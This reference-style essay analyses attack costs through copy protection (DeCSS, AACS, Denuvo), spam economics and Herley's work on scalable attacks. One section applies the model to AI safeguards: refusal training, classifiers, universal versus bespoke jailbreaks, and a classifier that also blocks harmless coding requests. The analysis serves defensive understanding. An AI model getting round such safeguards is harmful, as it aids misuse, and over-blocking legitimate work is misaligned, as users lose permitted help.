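# Reusable Exploits and Per-Attempt Costs: Why Defenders Win Some Security Contests and Lose Others

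## What determines the cost of an attack?

In computer security, the cost of an attack is the money, time and risk it takes to get past a defense. Part of that cost arises once, when somebody works out a method, and the rest arises each time anyone uses it. The balance between the two parts varies greatly from one security contest to another, and largely explains why some defenses hold up under constant attack while others fail within hours.

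For film DVDs, nearly all of the cost of an attack was in breaking the encryption the first time. The industry encrypted the discs, and in October 1999 a small group that included a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, released a program called DeCSS that undid the encryption. Ross Anderson's *Copyright and DRM* (2020), a chapter of his textbook on security engineering, recounts how lawyers' attempts to suppress the program only spread it further, onto T-shirts and into songs. Once the program was out, anyone who could download it could copy a film, a situation engineers call break-once-run-everywhere, or BORE. *Preventing Piracy While Preserving Privacy* (2005), an article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, argued that nearly every anti-piracy scheme of the time suffered from it.

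A spammer has to beat an email filter over and over, because one advertisement that gets through earns almost nothing. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) tracked a campaign of 350 million messages that brought 28 people as far as the purchase page. Filters learn to recognize repeated text, so spammers had to build software that makes each message different.

### The parts of the cost

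An exploit is a method that gets past a particular defense. Examples include DeCSS, a forged access card, and wording that a spam filter fails to catch.

The discovery cost, F, is what it costs to find and build an exploit the first time. Figures for F seldom become public, but Anderson gives one from a British pay-TV piracy case. Chris Cary, who sold forged cards for unlocking Sky's satellite channels, had a Canadian company reverse engineer the genuine card for $105,000. If he had sold a hypothetical 10,000 forgeries, discovery would have added $10.50 to the cost of each.

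The per-attempt cost, c, is the cost of each further use of the exploit. For Cary, that was the cost of making and selling one more card. For other attackers, it may be a fee, a fresh account, an hour of work or some added risk of arrest, which is hard to express in money.

An exploit also has a lifespan, the time from its first use until the defender closes it. The lifespan of DeCSS has never really ended, because the studios could not change the discs they had already sold.

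Attackers also differ in how many times they need to succeed. A volume-dependent attacker, such as a spammer, benefits only from succeeding many times, while a single-success attacker needs to succeed once. For example, a saboteur who wants to shut down one particular power station would gain little from a method for breaking into ten thousand others.

One formula ties these quantities together. It is a simplification drawn up for this reference, and it does not come from the security literature:

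**average cost per success = (F + cN) / (sN)**

The cost per success is the total spent on discovery and attempts divided by the expected number of successes, or (F + cN)/(sN). Here F is the cost of discovering the exploit, c is the cost of each attempt, N is the number of attempts that attackers make before the defender closes the exploit, and s is the chance that any one attempt succeeds. The expression can be split into F/(sN) + c/s. The first term is each success's share of the discovery cost, which shrinks as N grows. The second is the running cost of a success, which does not depend on N.

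An attacker who copies a shared exploit never pays F, so their cost per success is c/s. Kanich and colleagues use effectively the same quantity in their condition for a profitable mass mailing. The conversion rate times the profit on a sale must exceed the cost of delivering a message, so the profit on a sale must exceed c/s.

Two different things can hold N down. The attacker may simply not need more attempts, or the defender may end the exploit's lifespan while the attacker still wants more. Only the second is within the defender's control, which leaves the defender with four levers:

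- Raise F, by building a defense in which a working exploit is harder to find.
- Cut N, by noticing the exploit and closing it sooner.
- Raise c, with a fee, an identity check, or a penalty that attackers expect to suffer.
- Lower s, by stopping a larger share of attempts.

Email is an extreme example of the last of these. Google states in *Email that keeps your private information safe* that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing attempts and malware. The page is undated and the figure is Google's own, but if it is roughly right, a sender needs about a thousand messages to get one through, so each delivered message costs about a thousand times as much as sending one. Malicious files sent by email also seem to have short lifespans. According to Google's Workspace security whitepaper, 63% of the malicious documents that Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next, which is what one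 would expect if a file stops being useful soon after it first appears.

### A worked example

Suppose an exploit costs $10,000 to discover and $0.10 per attempt, and half of all attempts succeed. An attacker who wants one success needs two attempts on average, for a total of $10,000.20, almost all of it spent on discovery. An attacker who makes 100,000 attempts with the same exploit spends $10,000 on discovery and $10,000 on attempts, and gets 50,000 successes at $0.40 each.

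The table gives the cost per success for both attackers, and for a third who copies someone else's exploit, when the defender changes one factor at a time.

| Defender's change | Attacker who wants one success | Attacker who wants 100,000 attempts | Copier of a shared exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000.20 | $0.40 | $0.20 |
| Raise c to $1 | $10,002.00 | $2.20 | $2.00 |
| Close the exploit after 1,000 attempts | $10,000.20 | $20.20 | $0.20, until the closure |
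| Raise F to $100,000 | $100,000.20 | $2.20 | $0.20 |
| Lower s to 0.05 | $10,002.00 | $4.00 | $2.00 |

A charge of one dollar per attempt multiplies the high-volume attacker's costs more than fivefold, but adds only $1.80 to the $10,000 bill of an attacker who wants one success. Closing the exploit after 1,000 attempts hurts the high-volume attacker even more, because the discovery cost is then spread over 500 successes instead of 50,000. The charge makes it expensive to attack in volume and the fast fix limits how often an exploit can be reused, so neither has much effect on someone who buys a private exploit and uses it only twice.

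Lowering the success rate s to 0.05 does not stop the attacker in this example, who needs only one success and pays ten cents per try. The attacker then needs about twenty tries instead of two, which cost about two dollars in total. If each try risks prison, the per-attempt cost is far above ten cents, and the attacker may be unwilling to try more than once. A low success rate therefore protects against single-success attackers mainly where something else limits or punishes retries.

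Raising F tenfold doesn't change the copier's column. A high discovery cost protects a system only until one person finds an exploit and publishes it, and that person may not be motivated by money. Anderson describes hobbyists who removed the copy protection from early PC software for fun and competed to be the first to put the unprotected version online.

The formula is crude in several ways. It gives only averages, and an attacker who makes two attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, will fail at both a quarter of the time. It treats c and s as constant, although defenders learn from the attempts they see and attackers improve with practice. It also omits what a success is worth to the attacker. A spammer who earns $1 per sale will give up if each sale costs $2, while an intelligence service may consider $10,000 trivial. Finally, it leaves out the drawbacks of each defensive measure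 for the defender, which often include trouble for honest users.

### AI safeguards in the same terms

Developers of AI models now face these trade-offs. A model that can find software flaws for maintainers can also find them for thieves, so the developer has to allow most requests and block some. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company does this with Claude Fable 5, a model with strong cybersecurity skills that it released in June 2026 with several layers of protection.

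One layer of defense is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests. Another is the safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. With account monitoring, the company searches past conversations for signs of misuse and can then shut down the accounts responsible or repair the weakness they used. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly for this purpose. Access controls limit who can use each model. Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model but has fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

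A jailbreak is an exploit that uses prompts to get past an AI model's safeguards. Jailbreaks vary widely in how many requests they work for. A universal jailbreak is one reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, though studies define "most" differently. A bespoke jailbreak, which many sources call narrow or non-universal, works for one request or a few closely related ones.

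Whether a jailbreak is universal or bespoke determines how many questions a single discovery cost, F, can cover. An attacker with ten unrelated harmful questions incurs F once with a universal jailbreak, but may incur it ten times with bespoke ones, so that F starts to behave like a per-attempt cost. The total could still be low if each bespoke jailbreak is easy to find.

Anthropic's stated strategy closely fits this reading. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic wrote that it aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to detect and shut down successful ones quickly. These measures would limit reuse, raise F and cut N. Anthropic conceded that perfect resistance is probably not possible for any developer at present, and that someone will likely find a universal jailbreak eventually. On June 30, the day before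 Fable 5 became available again, Anthropic wrote that no one had yet found a universal jailbreak for the model.

The statement followed Amazon researchers' discovery of a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. On June 12, the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone. Anthropic maintained that weaker models could find the same flaws, but it trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. If that figure holds, s for this technique has fallen below 0.01, and a copier would need more than a hundred attempts per success on average. The figure covers only the reported technique, so it doesn't show how well a reworked version would do. The new classifier also blocks more of honest users' harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

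Part of the trouble in June was that the company and the government had no common way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since published a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, whose four axes separate costs much as the formula does. "Discoverability" measures how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work can score zero. "Ease of weaponization" measures the effort that remains once the attacker has the technique, which corresponds to c and s. "Breadth" counts how many distinct tasks the same technique works on. "Capability gain" measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, and so covers the value of a success, which the cost formula omits. A jailbreak that scores zero on capability gain gets the lowest severity rating, no matter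 how easy it is to obtain and use or how many tasks it works on. The scale is a proposal from a company with a product to sell, and other developers may define the severity levels differently.

All of the protections described so far assume a hosted model, which runs on the developer's machines and receives users' requests over the internet. The developer can change a classifier for everyone at once or close an account. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its parameters, the numbers that make up the trained system, are publicly available. Its users need no account with the developer, and no outside classifier screens their use of the model unless they install one. They can also retrain the model to remove its refusals and share the altered copy. If the developer later releases a safer version, the old files keep working. In this respect, an open-weight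 model is a shipped artifact, like a DVD, and an exploit against it can last as long as people keep copies.

### Four factors

The formula has only four symbols, but a defender rarely knows any of them precisely. Four broader facts about a contest do most to fix their values:

1. **Whether an exploit can be reused and shared.** This determines how many successes carry the discovery cost, and how many people escape it altogether by copying.
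2. **Whether the attacker needs volume.** A charge of a few cents can ruin a business that depends on millions of attempts, and it means nothing to somebody who needs one.
3. **What the attacker wants.** Profit, curiosity, ideology and state interest put very different ceilings on what a success is worth paying for. They also affect which costs count, since the threat of prosecution weighs more on a shopkeeper than on a foreign agency.
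4. **How fast the defender can change the target.** The answer sets the exploit's lifespan and with it the largest N the attacker can reach. It ranges from minutes, for some changes to a hosted service, to never, for a disc on somebody's shelf.

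## What happens when one break works for everyone?

Reusing an exploit does the most damage when the defender has sold many identical copies of the product it protects, because every owner can then use one expert's work.

DVDs show how this comes about. Every licensed player had to unscramble films from every studio, so the industry built one scrambling method into all of them. Each player also had to contain the secrets that unlock a disc, which put those secrets in millions of homes, where owners could take the players apart at leisure. Few owners had the skill to do this, but if one in a million has both the skill and the inclination, a product with ten million owners will have about ten such people among them.

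The expert then turns the finding into a program or a recipe that needs no skill to use. Dr. Dobb's mentions an extreme case from 2002, when people got past a multimillion-dollar CD protection scheme from Sony by drawing around the rim of the disc with a marker pen. That exploit fits in a sentence, and sending a sentence or a small program over the internet costs almost nothing, so everyone after the first person bears only the running cost, c/s.

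If any one of these conditions is missing, a break tends to stay local. Someone who learns to pick mechanical locks still has to pick each one in person, and teaching a second burglar takes time. But if an electronic lock has a software flaw, a device that exploits it lets anyone open every door with that model of lock. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, popularized the term "class break" for this kind of flaw, which defeats a whole class of systems.

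Writers on copy protection had their own names for the problem. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers, used "break-once, break everywhere". The technology policy blog Freedom to Tinker used "break once, infringe anywhere" the same year. A 2005 article in Dr. Dobb's used "Break-Once, Run Everywhere", or BORE.

The first two phrases describe different things that can spread. For Biddle and colleagues, it is the exploit, and a system is weak if a method that worked on one player also works on the others. In the Freedom to Tinker version, it is the unprotected film or song. A defender can stop an exploit from working on other players and still fail to stop the films from spreading. Suppose every player had a unique lock, so that breaking one didn't help an attacker break the rest. The owner of the broken player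 could still extract every film it was able to play, and those files would play on any computer.

### Why one leaked copy is enough

By "darknet", Biddle and colleagues meant all the ways in which people copy digital content for each other, from file-sharing networks to friends who swap discs. (The word now more often refers to hidden websites.) Their argument rests on three assumptions:

1. Some fraction of users will get hold of any widely distributed work in a form that they can copy.
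2. Users will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link the users to each other.

The first assumption depends mostly on how many customers have the work. If each of n customers independently has a small chance p of leaking it, the chance that nobody does is (1 − p)^n. With a p of one in 100,000, that chance is about 99.9% for a hundred customers but about one in 22,000 for a million. This illustrative calculation does not appear in the paper, but it shows why the engineers limited their argument to mass-market goods and left out military and industrial secrets, which few people ever hold.

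Under the second and third assumptions, a single leaked copy is enough for the file to spread. Each person who downloads it can pass it on, so the original leaker doesn't have to supply everyone, and nobody else has to defeat the protection. Stronger protection makes the first leak harder but doesn't stop later copying, because the leaked copies are unprotected.

The third assumption varies most in practice. Before the mid-1990s, people passed floppy disks and cassettes around by hand or post, and a copy could take days or weeks to arrive. Biddle and colleagues accepted that if people shared only within small, isolated groups, even a scheme that was easy to break would work very well. If an exploit costs $10,000 to discover, 50,000 connected people can split the cost at 20 cents each. If the same people live in a thousand closed groups of fifty, each group has to pay for its own break, at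 $200 per person.

At the opposite extreme, a network delivers every file to everyone instantly, and the engineers thought even sophisticated protection would fail against it. They expected real networks to fall somewhere in between, with slow connections and poor search delaying the spread of copies. They had no measurements of how fast files spread, and called for some. Freedom to Tinker's summary of the paper went further, concluding that copy protection has to be perfect once file sharing is widespread, but the paper itself leaves open the possibility that protection is useful even if it only delays copying.

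### DVDs and the discs that came after them

According to *Copyright and DRM*, Hollywood would not release its best films on DVD without copy protection, and engineers added the Content Scrambling System (CSS) at the last minute. They limited its keys to 40 bits so that manufacturers could export players from the United States. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, but mistakes in the design made CSS only as strong as a system with a 16-bit key. An ordinary computer could quickly try all 65,536 values of a key that short.

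Linux users also had a reason to break CSS that had little to do with piracy. The DVD consortium required makers of player software to obscure how their programs worked. Linux is an open-source operating system whose users expect to read the code, so no approved player suited it. As shops replaced PCs that had CD drives with ones that had DVD drives, Linux users had to break CSS or move to Windows. Anderson thought one of them was bound to succeed eventually.

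DeCSS, a program that unscrambled DVDs, worked for everyone because all discs and players shared the same scrambling method. Each manufacturer had its own player keys, and every disc carried about 400 copies of the key to its film, each encrypted with a different player key. In principle, the studios could have left out the copies for a compromised manufacturer on future discs, but this would have stopped its honest customers from watching new films. It would also have achieved little, because the scrambling was so weak that attackers could work out the remaining player keys.

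The designers of the next generation of discs, HD-DVD and Blu-ray, tried to fix this problem. Their Advanced Access Content System (AACS) used modern encryption and gave individual players distinct sets of keys. Each new disc carries a block of data that lets any player whose keys have not been revoked calculate the key to the film. If one player's keys leak, the licensing body changes the block on future discs so that the leaked keys cannot be used to calculate the film's key, while other players continue to work.

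An operator can exclude one player out of millions with only a few messages if the players' shared keys are arranged in a tree. Anderson describes how the pay-TV system Eurocrypt did this. Each subscriber's card is a leaf of the tree and holds the keys for every fork between itself and the root. A tree for ten million cards needs about 24 levels. To cut off one card, the operator replaces only the keys on that card's path and sends the replacements to everyone else, which takes roughly two messages per level and fewer than fifty in total. AACS used a more elaborate tree based on the same idea.

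Revocation was first seriously tested almost immediately, in the winter of 2006–07, when hobbyists extracted AACS keys from the memory of software players on ordinary PCs. One of the 32-character keys soon spread across the web. The licensing body revoked the compromised keys, and users of the affected players had to install an update before they could watch new releases. In May 2007, about a week before the first discs with the revised block reached shops, reports appeared that somebody had already extracted the new key.

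So revocation could protect only films that the studios had not yet pressed, and only until attackers found another key. It couldn't protect discs already sold, which still worked with the old keys, or films that somebody had already copied. It also depended on knowing which player had leaked its keys, which was much harder to work out if the attacker kept those keys private and published only the keys to individual films. Unlike CSS, AACS raised F and made each exploit cover fewer films, but one leak was still enough to expose a film.

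### Denuvo and the value of twelve weeks

Denuvo, a protection system for PC games, did better for most of a decade. The Austrian firm of the same name introduced it in 2014 with the football game *FIFA 15*. Denuvo places its checks inside the game's own code. TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* describes how crackers, the people who remove copy protection, traditionally traced those checks and patched the game around them. This could take months, and crackers had to repeat the work for each new game.

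Denuvo is therefore only a partial exception to the BORE problem. A crack for one game worked for every player of that game, just as DeCSS worked for every DVD owner. But it was of little use against other games, so attackers incurred F again with each release. That can be enough for a game publisher, since most of the revenue arrives soon after launch.

William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, estimated how much that delay is worth. He studied 86 games with Denuvo that appeared on Steam, the largest PC game store, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Publishers rarely disclose sales, so he estimated them indirectly. KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* reports that he combined the number of new user reviews with the average number of active players, using player counts only for single-player games.

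Simply comparing cracked games with uncracked ones could mislead, because crackers might target the most popular titles first. Volckmann looked for traits that would predict a fast crack and, as heise online's *Games* notes, found that neither price nor user ratings did. That allowed him to treat the date of a crack as roughly random. He could then estimate what an early crack cost by comparing otherwise similar games, such as one cracked in its second week and another in its tenth.

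He found that a crack reduced revenue by about 19% in each week after it appeared, so the total loss depended on how much revenue was still to come. App2Top gives his figures for the total loss as about 20% for a game cracked in its release week, 5% for one cracked after six weeks, and almost nothing after twelve. If the weekly loss stayed near 19%, a 5% total loss means that only about a quarter of the revenue was still to come after six weeks.

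Across the whole sample, Denuvo protected a mean of 15% and a median of 20% of total revenue, according to HotHardware's *Study Claims Quick Denuvo DRM Cracks Will Cost Game Publishers Big Money*. heise online gives the same figures for revenue in the first twelve weeks, but the difference is small if games earn little after that. One would expect the median to exceed the mean if most games stayed uncracked through the main sales period and a minority were cracked early. KitGuru's report that Denuvo usually survived the first twelve weeks supports this explanation.

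The estimate is uncertain because it uses reviews and player counts as a stand-in for revenue, and because crackers may have chosen their targets by something Volckmann did not measure. Every game in the sample used Denuvo, so the estimate compares early cracks with late ones and leaves out customers who refused to buy a game because Denuvo was in it. Volckmann saw little reason to keep Denuvo in a game for more than three months, given its technical side effects and unpopularity. TechSpot reports that large publishers such as Ubisoft and EA already tend to remove it some months after launch.

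### What changed in 2026

Early in 2026, crackers found a way around Denuvo that did not require months of work on each game. They used a hypervisor, software that runs beneath the operating system, to return false results to Denuvo's checks, so pirated copies ran as though they were genuine. *Resident Evil Requiem* appeared on pirate sites within hours of its release, and TorrentFreak reported the same for *Crimson Desert* and *Life is Strange: Reunion*. In April, DSOGaming reported a working bypass for *Pragmata* the day before the game went on sale.

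Soon afterwards, Maruccia wrote in *Denuvo may have reached the end* that a crack or a bypass existed for practically every known PC game with Denuvo, apart from a few virtual-reality titles that lacked what crackers would consider a proper release. DenuvOwO, the group behind many of the bypasses, was looking for working copies of those titles. This suggests that each game still took some preparation, and that the bypass was not quite a single program for everything. The work of discovery was now divided between developing a general method, which crackers could reuse, and fitting that method to each new game. Only the fitting had to be repeated, so the recurring work had shrunk from weeks or months to hours.

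The bypass was free to download, but its users had to switch off an important layer of Windows security. TorrentFreak also reported that PCs with Intel processors suffered from poor performance and instability. An administrator of the forum where much of this work took place warned that a flaw in the hypervisor driver could give an intruder complete and undetectable access to a user's machine. In the cost formula, these drawbacks all belong to c, the cost of each use, which can be high for somebody who keeps a bank login on the same computer.

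That may explain why the older kind of crack survived. An anonymous cracker called voices38 continued to patch games one at a time, and Outlook Respawn reported that a full crack of *Resident Evil Requiem* took just over a month. Van der Sar noted in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker ‘voices38’ for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that these cracks were popular because they left Windows security alone. Over the summer, voices38 released cracks more often, and in September released five in a single day.

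Irdeto first worked on a technical fix and then turned to lawyers. At the end of March it told TorrentFreak that it was preparing updated protection for the affected games, and promised that the updates would not slow the games down. It is unclear whether the updates brought back the old delay. An update can't remove playable copies that people have already downloaded, though it may protect the next release.

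In mid-September, Denuvo sued voices38 in a federal court in California over 26 games, under the American law that prohibits breaking digital locks. Van der Sar expected the company to seek the cracker's identity from Reddit, Discord and Valve, the owner of Steam. By the end of the month, DenuvOwO had announced that it was giving up. Sobiraj (2026), in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*, connected the decision to Irdeto's attempt to identify voices38, although the lawsuit did not name DenuvOwO.

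No one knows how much money the bypasses have cost publishers. On Volckmann's estimates, a crack on release day would put a game at the 20% end of his range, and a full crack after a month, as with *Resident Evil Requiem*, would fall between 5% and 20%. But his data end in 2022 and come from cracks that people could run without weakening their own computers. The bypasses are riskier and less stable, so they may tempt fewer buyers away.

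### Does reuse always favor the attacker?

A reusable exploit often defeats a protection mechanism, but the business that relies on that mechanism can still do well. CSS failed completely in 1999, yet Anderson notes that by 2008 Disney was making most of its money from DVD sales. He had expected something like this in 2001, because sending a film took hours even over a fast home connection and hard disks were still small, so buying or renting the disc was less trouble.

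Biddle and colleagues had concluded from this observation that a seller who competes with free copies has to compete on convenience and low price. More protection can make matters worse, because a locked song that plays on only three devices is worth less to a customer than the pirated file. They also pointed out that few people would struggle to download a film when they could rent it for a few dollars.

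The music and film industries eventually moved in this direction, though newcomers such as Spotify and Netflix gained the most. Subscribers to a streaming service can still record what they watch, so the darknet paper's first assumption still holds. Its second assumption, that people would bother to copy, weakened. Anderson credits broadband and subscriptions with ending most of the old fight over copying, but his history doesn't measure how much of the change came from convenience, lower prices or fear of lawsuits.

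Software companies went a step further and kept part of the product on their own servers, so customers never received a complete program to copy. Biddle and colleagues' argument concerns digital works that customers receive whole, such as songs, films and programs. It applies much less to a service that works only while the supplier answers requests.

Legal action has had mixed results, depending largely on whether attackers still have work to do. DeCSS was already finished when the lawsuits began. Injunctions drew attention to it, and when Norway prosecuted Johansen, an appeal court acquitted him in 2003. Stopping him would not have affected the millions of people who could already download the program. But Denuvo's opponents have to prepare something for each new game, so scaring off a few skilled people can delay the next crack even if every earlier one stays online. The effect may not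 last, since others can continue developing the general method DenuvOwO used.

Legal pressure has also worked against central points in the distribution network. Early music sites disappeared soon after copyright owners sent threatening letters, and Napster, the first popular file-sharing service, had to shut down because it kept a central index of who had which songs. Later networks had no central index, but Biddle and colleagues still thought them vulnerable because a small share of users supplied most of the files from traceable addresses.

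An exploit also spreads less widely when the attacker sells it instead of giving it away. Chris Cary, who sold forged Sky cards in the 1990s, had reason to keep the Canadian reverse engineering secret, since competitors could have used a published design to undercut him. His customers could not copy the exploit for free, so they had to buy each card from him. By the middle of 1995, pirate cards were costing Sky about 5% of its revenue, a serious loss but far from the collapse that a free and simple method might have caused. Selling in volume also exposed him, because he needed a sales office. Sky's security consultants placed a spy there who photocopied documents that later helped convict him.

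But secrecy can also hurt the defender. Everyone could see DeCSS, including the engineers who went on to design AACS. If an attacker uses a private exploit sparingly, the defender may not know that anything needs repair. Such an exploit reaches fewer targets but can last longer against each of them.

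## Does the attacker need many successes or only one?

An attacker can use an exploit sparingly only if each success is worth a lot. Someone who earns a few dollars per victim needs thousands of victims, and so needs a cheap way to reach them.

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, has built much of his work on this difference. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, divided attacks by how their costs grow. The cost of a scalable attack hardly depends on how many people the attacker goes after. A non-scalable or targeted attack takes some effort for every person. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, put this in symbols. If C(N) is the cost of attacking N people, an attack is scalable when

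**C(2N) ≪ 2 · C(N)**

In words, reaching twice as many people costs much less than twice as much. An attack is non-scalable when C(N) is proportional to N.

With one attempt per person, C(N) is F + cN from the cost formula. Suppose discovery costs $10,000 and each attempt costs ten cents. Going from 1,000 people to 2,000 raises the total by 1%, from $10,100 to $10,200. If each attempt costs $20 because somebody has to research the target first, the same step raises the total from $30,000 to $50,000. The ten-cent attack also stops being scalable eventually, since going from one million people to two million nearly doubles the total. Herley wrote that any cost proportional to N makes an attack non-scalable, but in practice a very small one matters only once N is large.

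Mass phishing, in which criminals send everyone the same fake message from a bank, is scalable, and so are worms that spread from computer to computer unaided. Reading somebody's screen from across the room isn't scalable, because getting close to a million people takes far more effort than getting close to one. A phishing message that the attacker writes for one person isn't scalable either, although it is more likely to work. Herley thinks only a minority of attack types are scalable, even though those types account for most of the attacks people see.

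The two kinds of attacker look for different victims. When costs grow more slowly than rewards, "you attack everyone as often as possible," Herley told a 2010 workshop, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*. A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people and so needs richer victims. Suppose a spammer spends $10,000 to reach a million people and takes $200 from each of 100 victims. With the same budget, a targeted attacker who spends $50 per person can reach only 200 people. If one in twenty falls for the attack, the attacker must take $2,000 from each of the ten victims to match the spammer.

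The targeted attacker therefore needs wealth to be concentrated in a few people whom she can identify. Wealth and fame are both distributed this way, which helps her. But it also means that most people are worth less than the average, so attacking them would lower her return.

Scalable attacks have their own drawback. A message that reaches millions of people also reaches defenders, and rival criminals can learn from it what works.

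### Why many careless people are never harmed

Security engineers traditionally imagine one defender, Alice, facing one attacker who keeps trying until something works. Alice has to block every possible attack, because the attacker will find whichever one she missed. Herley pointed out in 2016 that this model cannot apply to everyone. The internet had about two billion users, so even if there were two million attackers, each would have a thousand users to target.

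In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Herley used this mismatch to explain why most people come to no harm despite poor security. They distinguished two kinds of defense. Alice has a weakest-link defense, which is only as good as its worst gap. An attacker who targets a whole population faces a sum-of-effort defense, in which the attacker's return depends on how well people are protected on average. The attacker may know that many people have left a gap open without knowing which people.

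Their example is a password based on the name of the owner's dog. Someone who knows the dog's name can easily get into the account, but a criminal who wants to try this on a million strangers has to learn a million dogs' names. Suppose each name costs $1 to learn, and one in 10,000 opens a bank account. The criminal then spends $10,000 on research for every account opened, which is more than most accounts hold. People with these weak passwords are safe because they are too rare for the criminal to recover the cost of finding them. They would lose this protection if the research became cheap, and they don't have it against a former partner who knows the dog's name.

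A thief who gets into an account still has to get the money out. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers once they discover them, as Herley's 2016 paper describes, so the thief needs a "money mule", someone who receives the stolen money and sends it on in a form the bank cannot recall. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers before the bank notices. Recruiting mules doesn't scale the way stealing passwords may, and Herley considers the supply of mules the real limit on this kind of theft.

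Florêncio and Herley's argument is one possible explanation of how widespread carelessness can coexist with limited harm. Banks' fraud checks also stop thefts, and some victims never notice the attack. The argument applies only to attackers who want money and care about their average return. An attacker with a grudge against Alice doesn't care what the other two billion accounts would have yielded.

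### Why scammers say they are from Nigeria

One well-known fraud starts with an email from a stranger who claims to have a fortune to move out of the country and offers a share to anyone who helps. The scammer then charges victims a series of invented fees. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) found that 51% of the emails in an online collection of such scams named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34% named another West African country. This is puzzling because many people know Nigeria mainly as the setting for this fraud, and a scammer who invents the rest of the story could just as easily claim to write from Switzerland.

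Herley's answer is that the scammer is trying to avoid wasting time. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but each reply leads to days or weeks of correspondence. People who reply and then back out before paying are the scammer's false positives, who cost effort and bring in nothing. Herley calls the people who would go on to pay "viable", and calls their share of the population the density, d. If each conversation costs c and each viable person brings a net gain of G, then conversing with everyone pays only when

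**d > c / (G + c)**

If one person in a hundred is viable, the gain has to be more than 99 times the cost of a conversation.

The scammer cannot tell who is gullible, but an absurd email discourages most other people from replying. Suppose a plausible email brings 10,000 replies, and 50 of these people eventually pay $2,000 each. If every conversation costs $20, the scammer earns $100,000 and spends $200,000. An absurd email that mentions Nigeria brings only 500 replies, and 30 of these people pay. The scammer now earns $60,000 and spends $10,000. The absurd email brings in 20 fewer paying victims, but the scammer makes a $50,000 profit instead of a $100,000 loss.

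These figures are only an illustration. Herley did not have scammers' accounts and did not compare the earnings of emails that named Nigeria with those of emails that didn't. Scammers may have arrived at the wording without this reasoning, by copying whatever had worked for others.

His model also implies that as viable people become rarer, the number of victims falls faster than the number of viable people. In one example, the attacker can rank a viable person above a non-viable one 90% of the time, and the net gain is nine times the cost. If 10% of people are viable, the most profitable strategy is to attack about 82% of them, along with 18% of everyone else. If only 1% are viable, the attacker has to be much choosier and attacks only 34% of them. The tenfold drop in viable people therefore reduces the number of victims by a factor of about 24.

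Variety among the victims has a similar effect. If the same viable people are split evenly among twenty weaknesses, each of which needs a separate attack, the share that is profitable to attack falls from 34% to about 2%. Everyone is as vulnerable as before, but attacks are less profitable because each group is too small to be worth searching for.

Defenders can lower the share of viable targets by adding fake ones. Some volunteers answer scam emails to waste the senders' time, and Herley suggested that banks could create phantom accounts to waste criminals' effort. The tactic works only against attackers who have to make a profit on average and cannot easily tell a decoy from a real target.

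### What a million spam messages earn

The study of spam sales by Kanich and colleagues provides figures for a scalable attack. They studied Storm, a network of infected home computers that sent spam on its operators' orders. Some of the infected computers relayed these orders to others. The researchers ran eight of these relays and changed the links in the spam that passed through, so that they led to a copy of the advertised pharmacy's website. When a visitor tried to check out, the site returned an error. The researchers counted each such visitor as a sale, although they could not know whether the visitor would have paid.

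Over 26 days in March and April 2008, the affected machines tried to send about 347.6 million pharmacy emails. Mail servers accepted roughly a quarter of them, and many of those ended up in spam folders. The site received 10,522 visits, not counting automated ones. Visitors attempted 28 purchases, or one for every 12.4 million emails, worth a total of $2,731.88.

The revenue works out to $7.86 per million messages. Spammers usually advertised somebody else's pharmacy for a commission, which Kanich and colleagues put at 40–50%. At 50%, the spammer earns about $3.93 per million messages and breaks even if sending them costs that much. The table shows the result at other costs.

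| Cost of sending a million messages | Cost of the whole campaign | Result after a 50% commission |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $695 | $671 profit |
| $3.93 | $1,366 | breaks even |
| $5 | $1,738 | $372 loss |
| $80 | $27,807 | $26,441 loss |
| $102 | $35,454 | $34,088 loss |

Raising the cost from $2 to $5 per million messages adds only three ten-thousandths of a cent per message, but it turns the profit into a loss. The last row adds a charge of one hundredth of a cent per message to the costs of a spammer who spends $2 per million. The charge adds more than $1,200 to the cost of each sale, which earns a commission of about $49. Someone who sends 10,000 ordinary emails a year would pay $1. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed a charge of this kind in 1992, in the form of computing work by the sender.

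The $80 in the table is roughly what spammers for hire were said to charge at the time, about twenty times the break-even cost. Yet Storm kept advertising the pharmacy. Kanich and colleagues suspected that its operators were running the campaign themselves instead of paying someone to send it. Their main expense would then have been writing and maintaining the software, which the researchers guessed took two or three good programmers. In the cost formula, such a business has almost all of its costs in F and survives by making N enormous. The researchers had intercepted only about 1.5% of the network, and estimated that the whole network could bring in about $3.5 million in sales a year.

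The break-even figure is rough because it rests on only 28 sales. Chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about $2.60 to $5.70 per million. Kanich and colleagues warned against applying their sales rate to other campaigns, and spam filters have changed a great deal since 2008. Other campaigns are probably also sensitive to small costs, because any sender who needs millions of messages per sale pays each extra cost per message millions of times.

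### A few banks behind most of the spam

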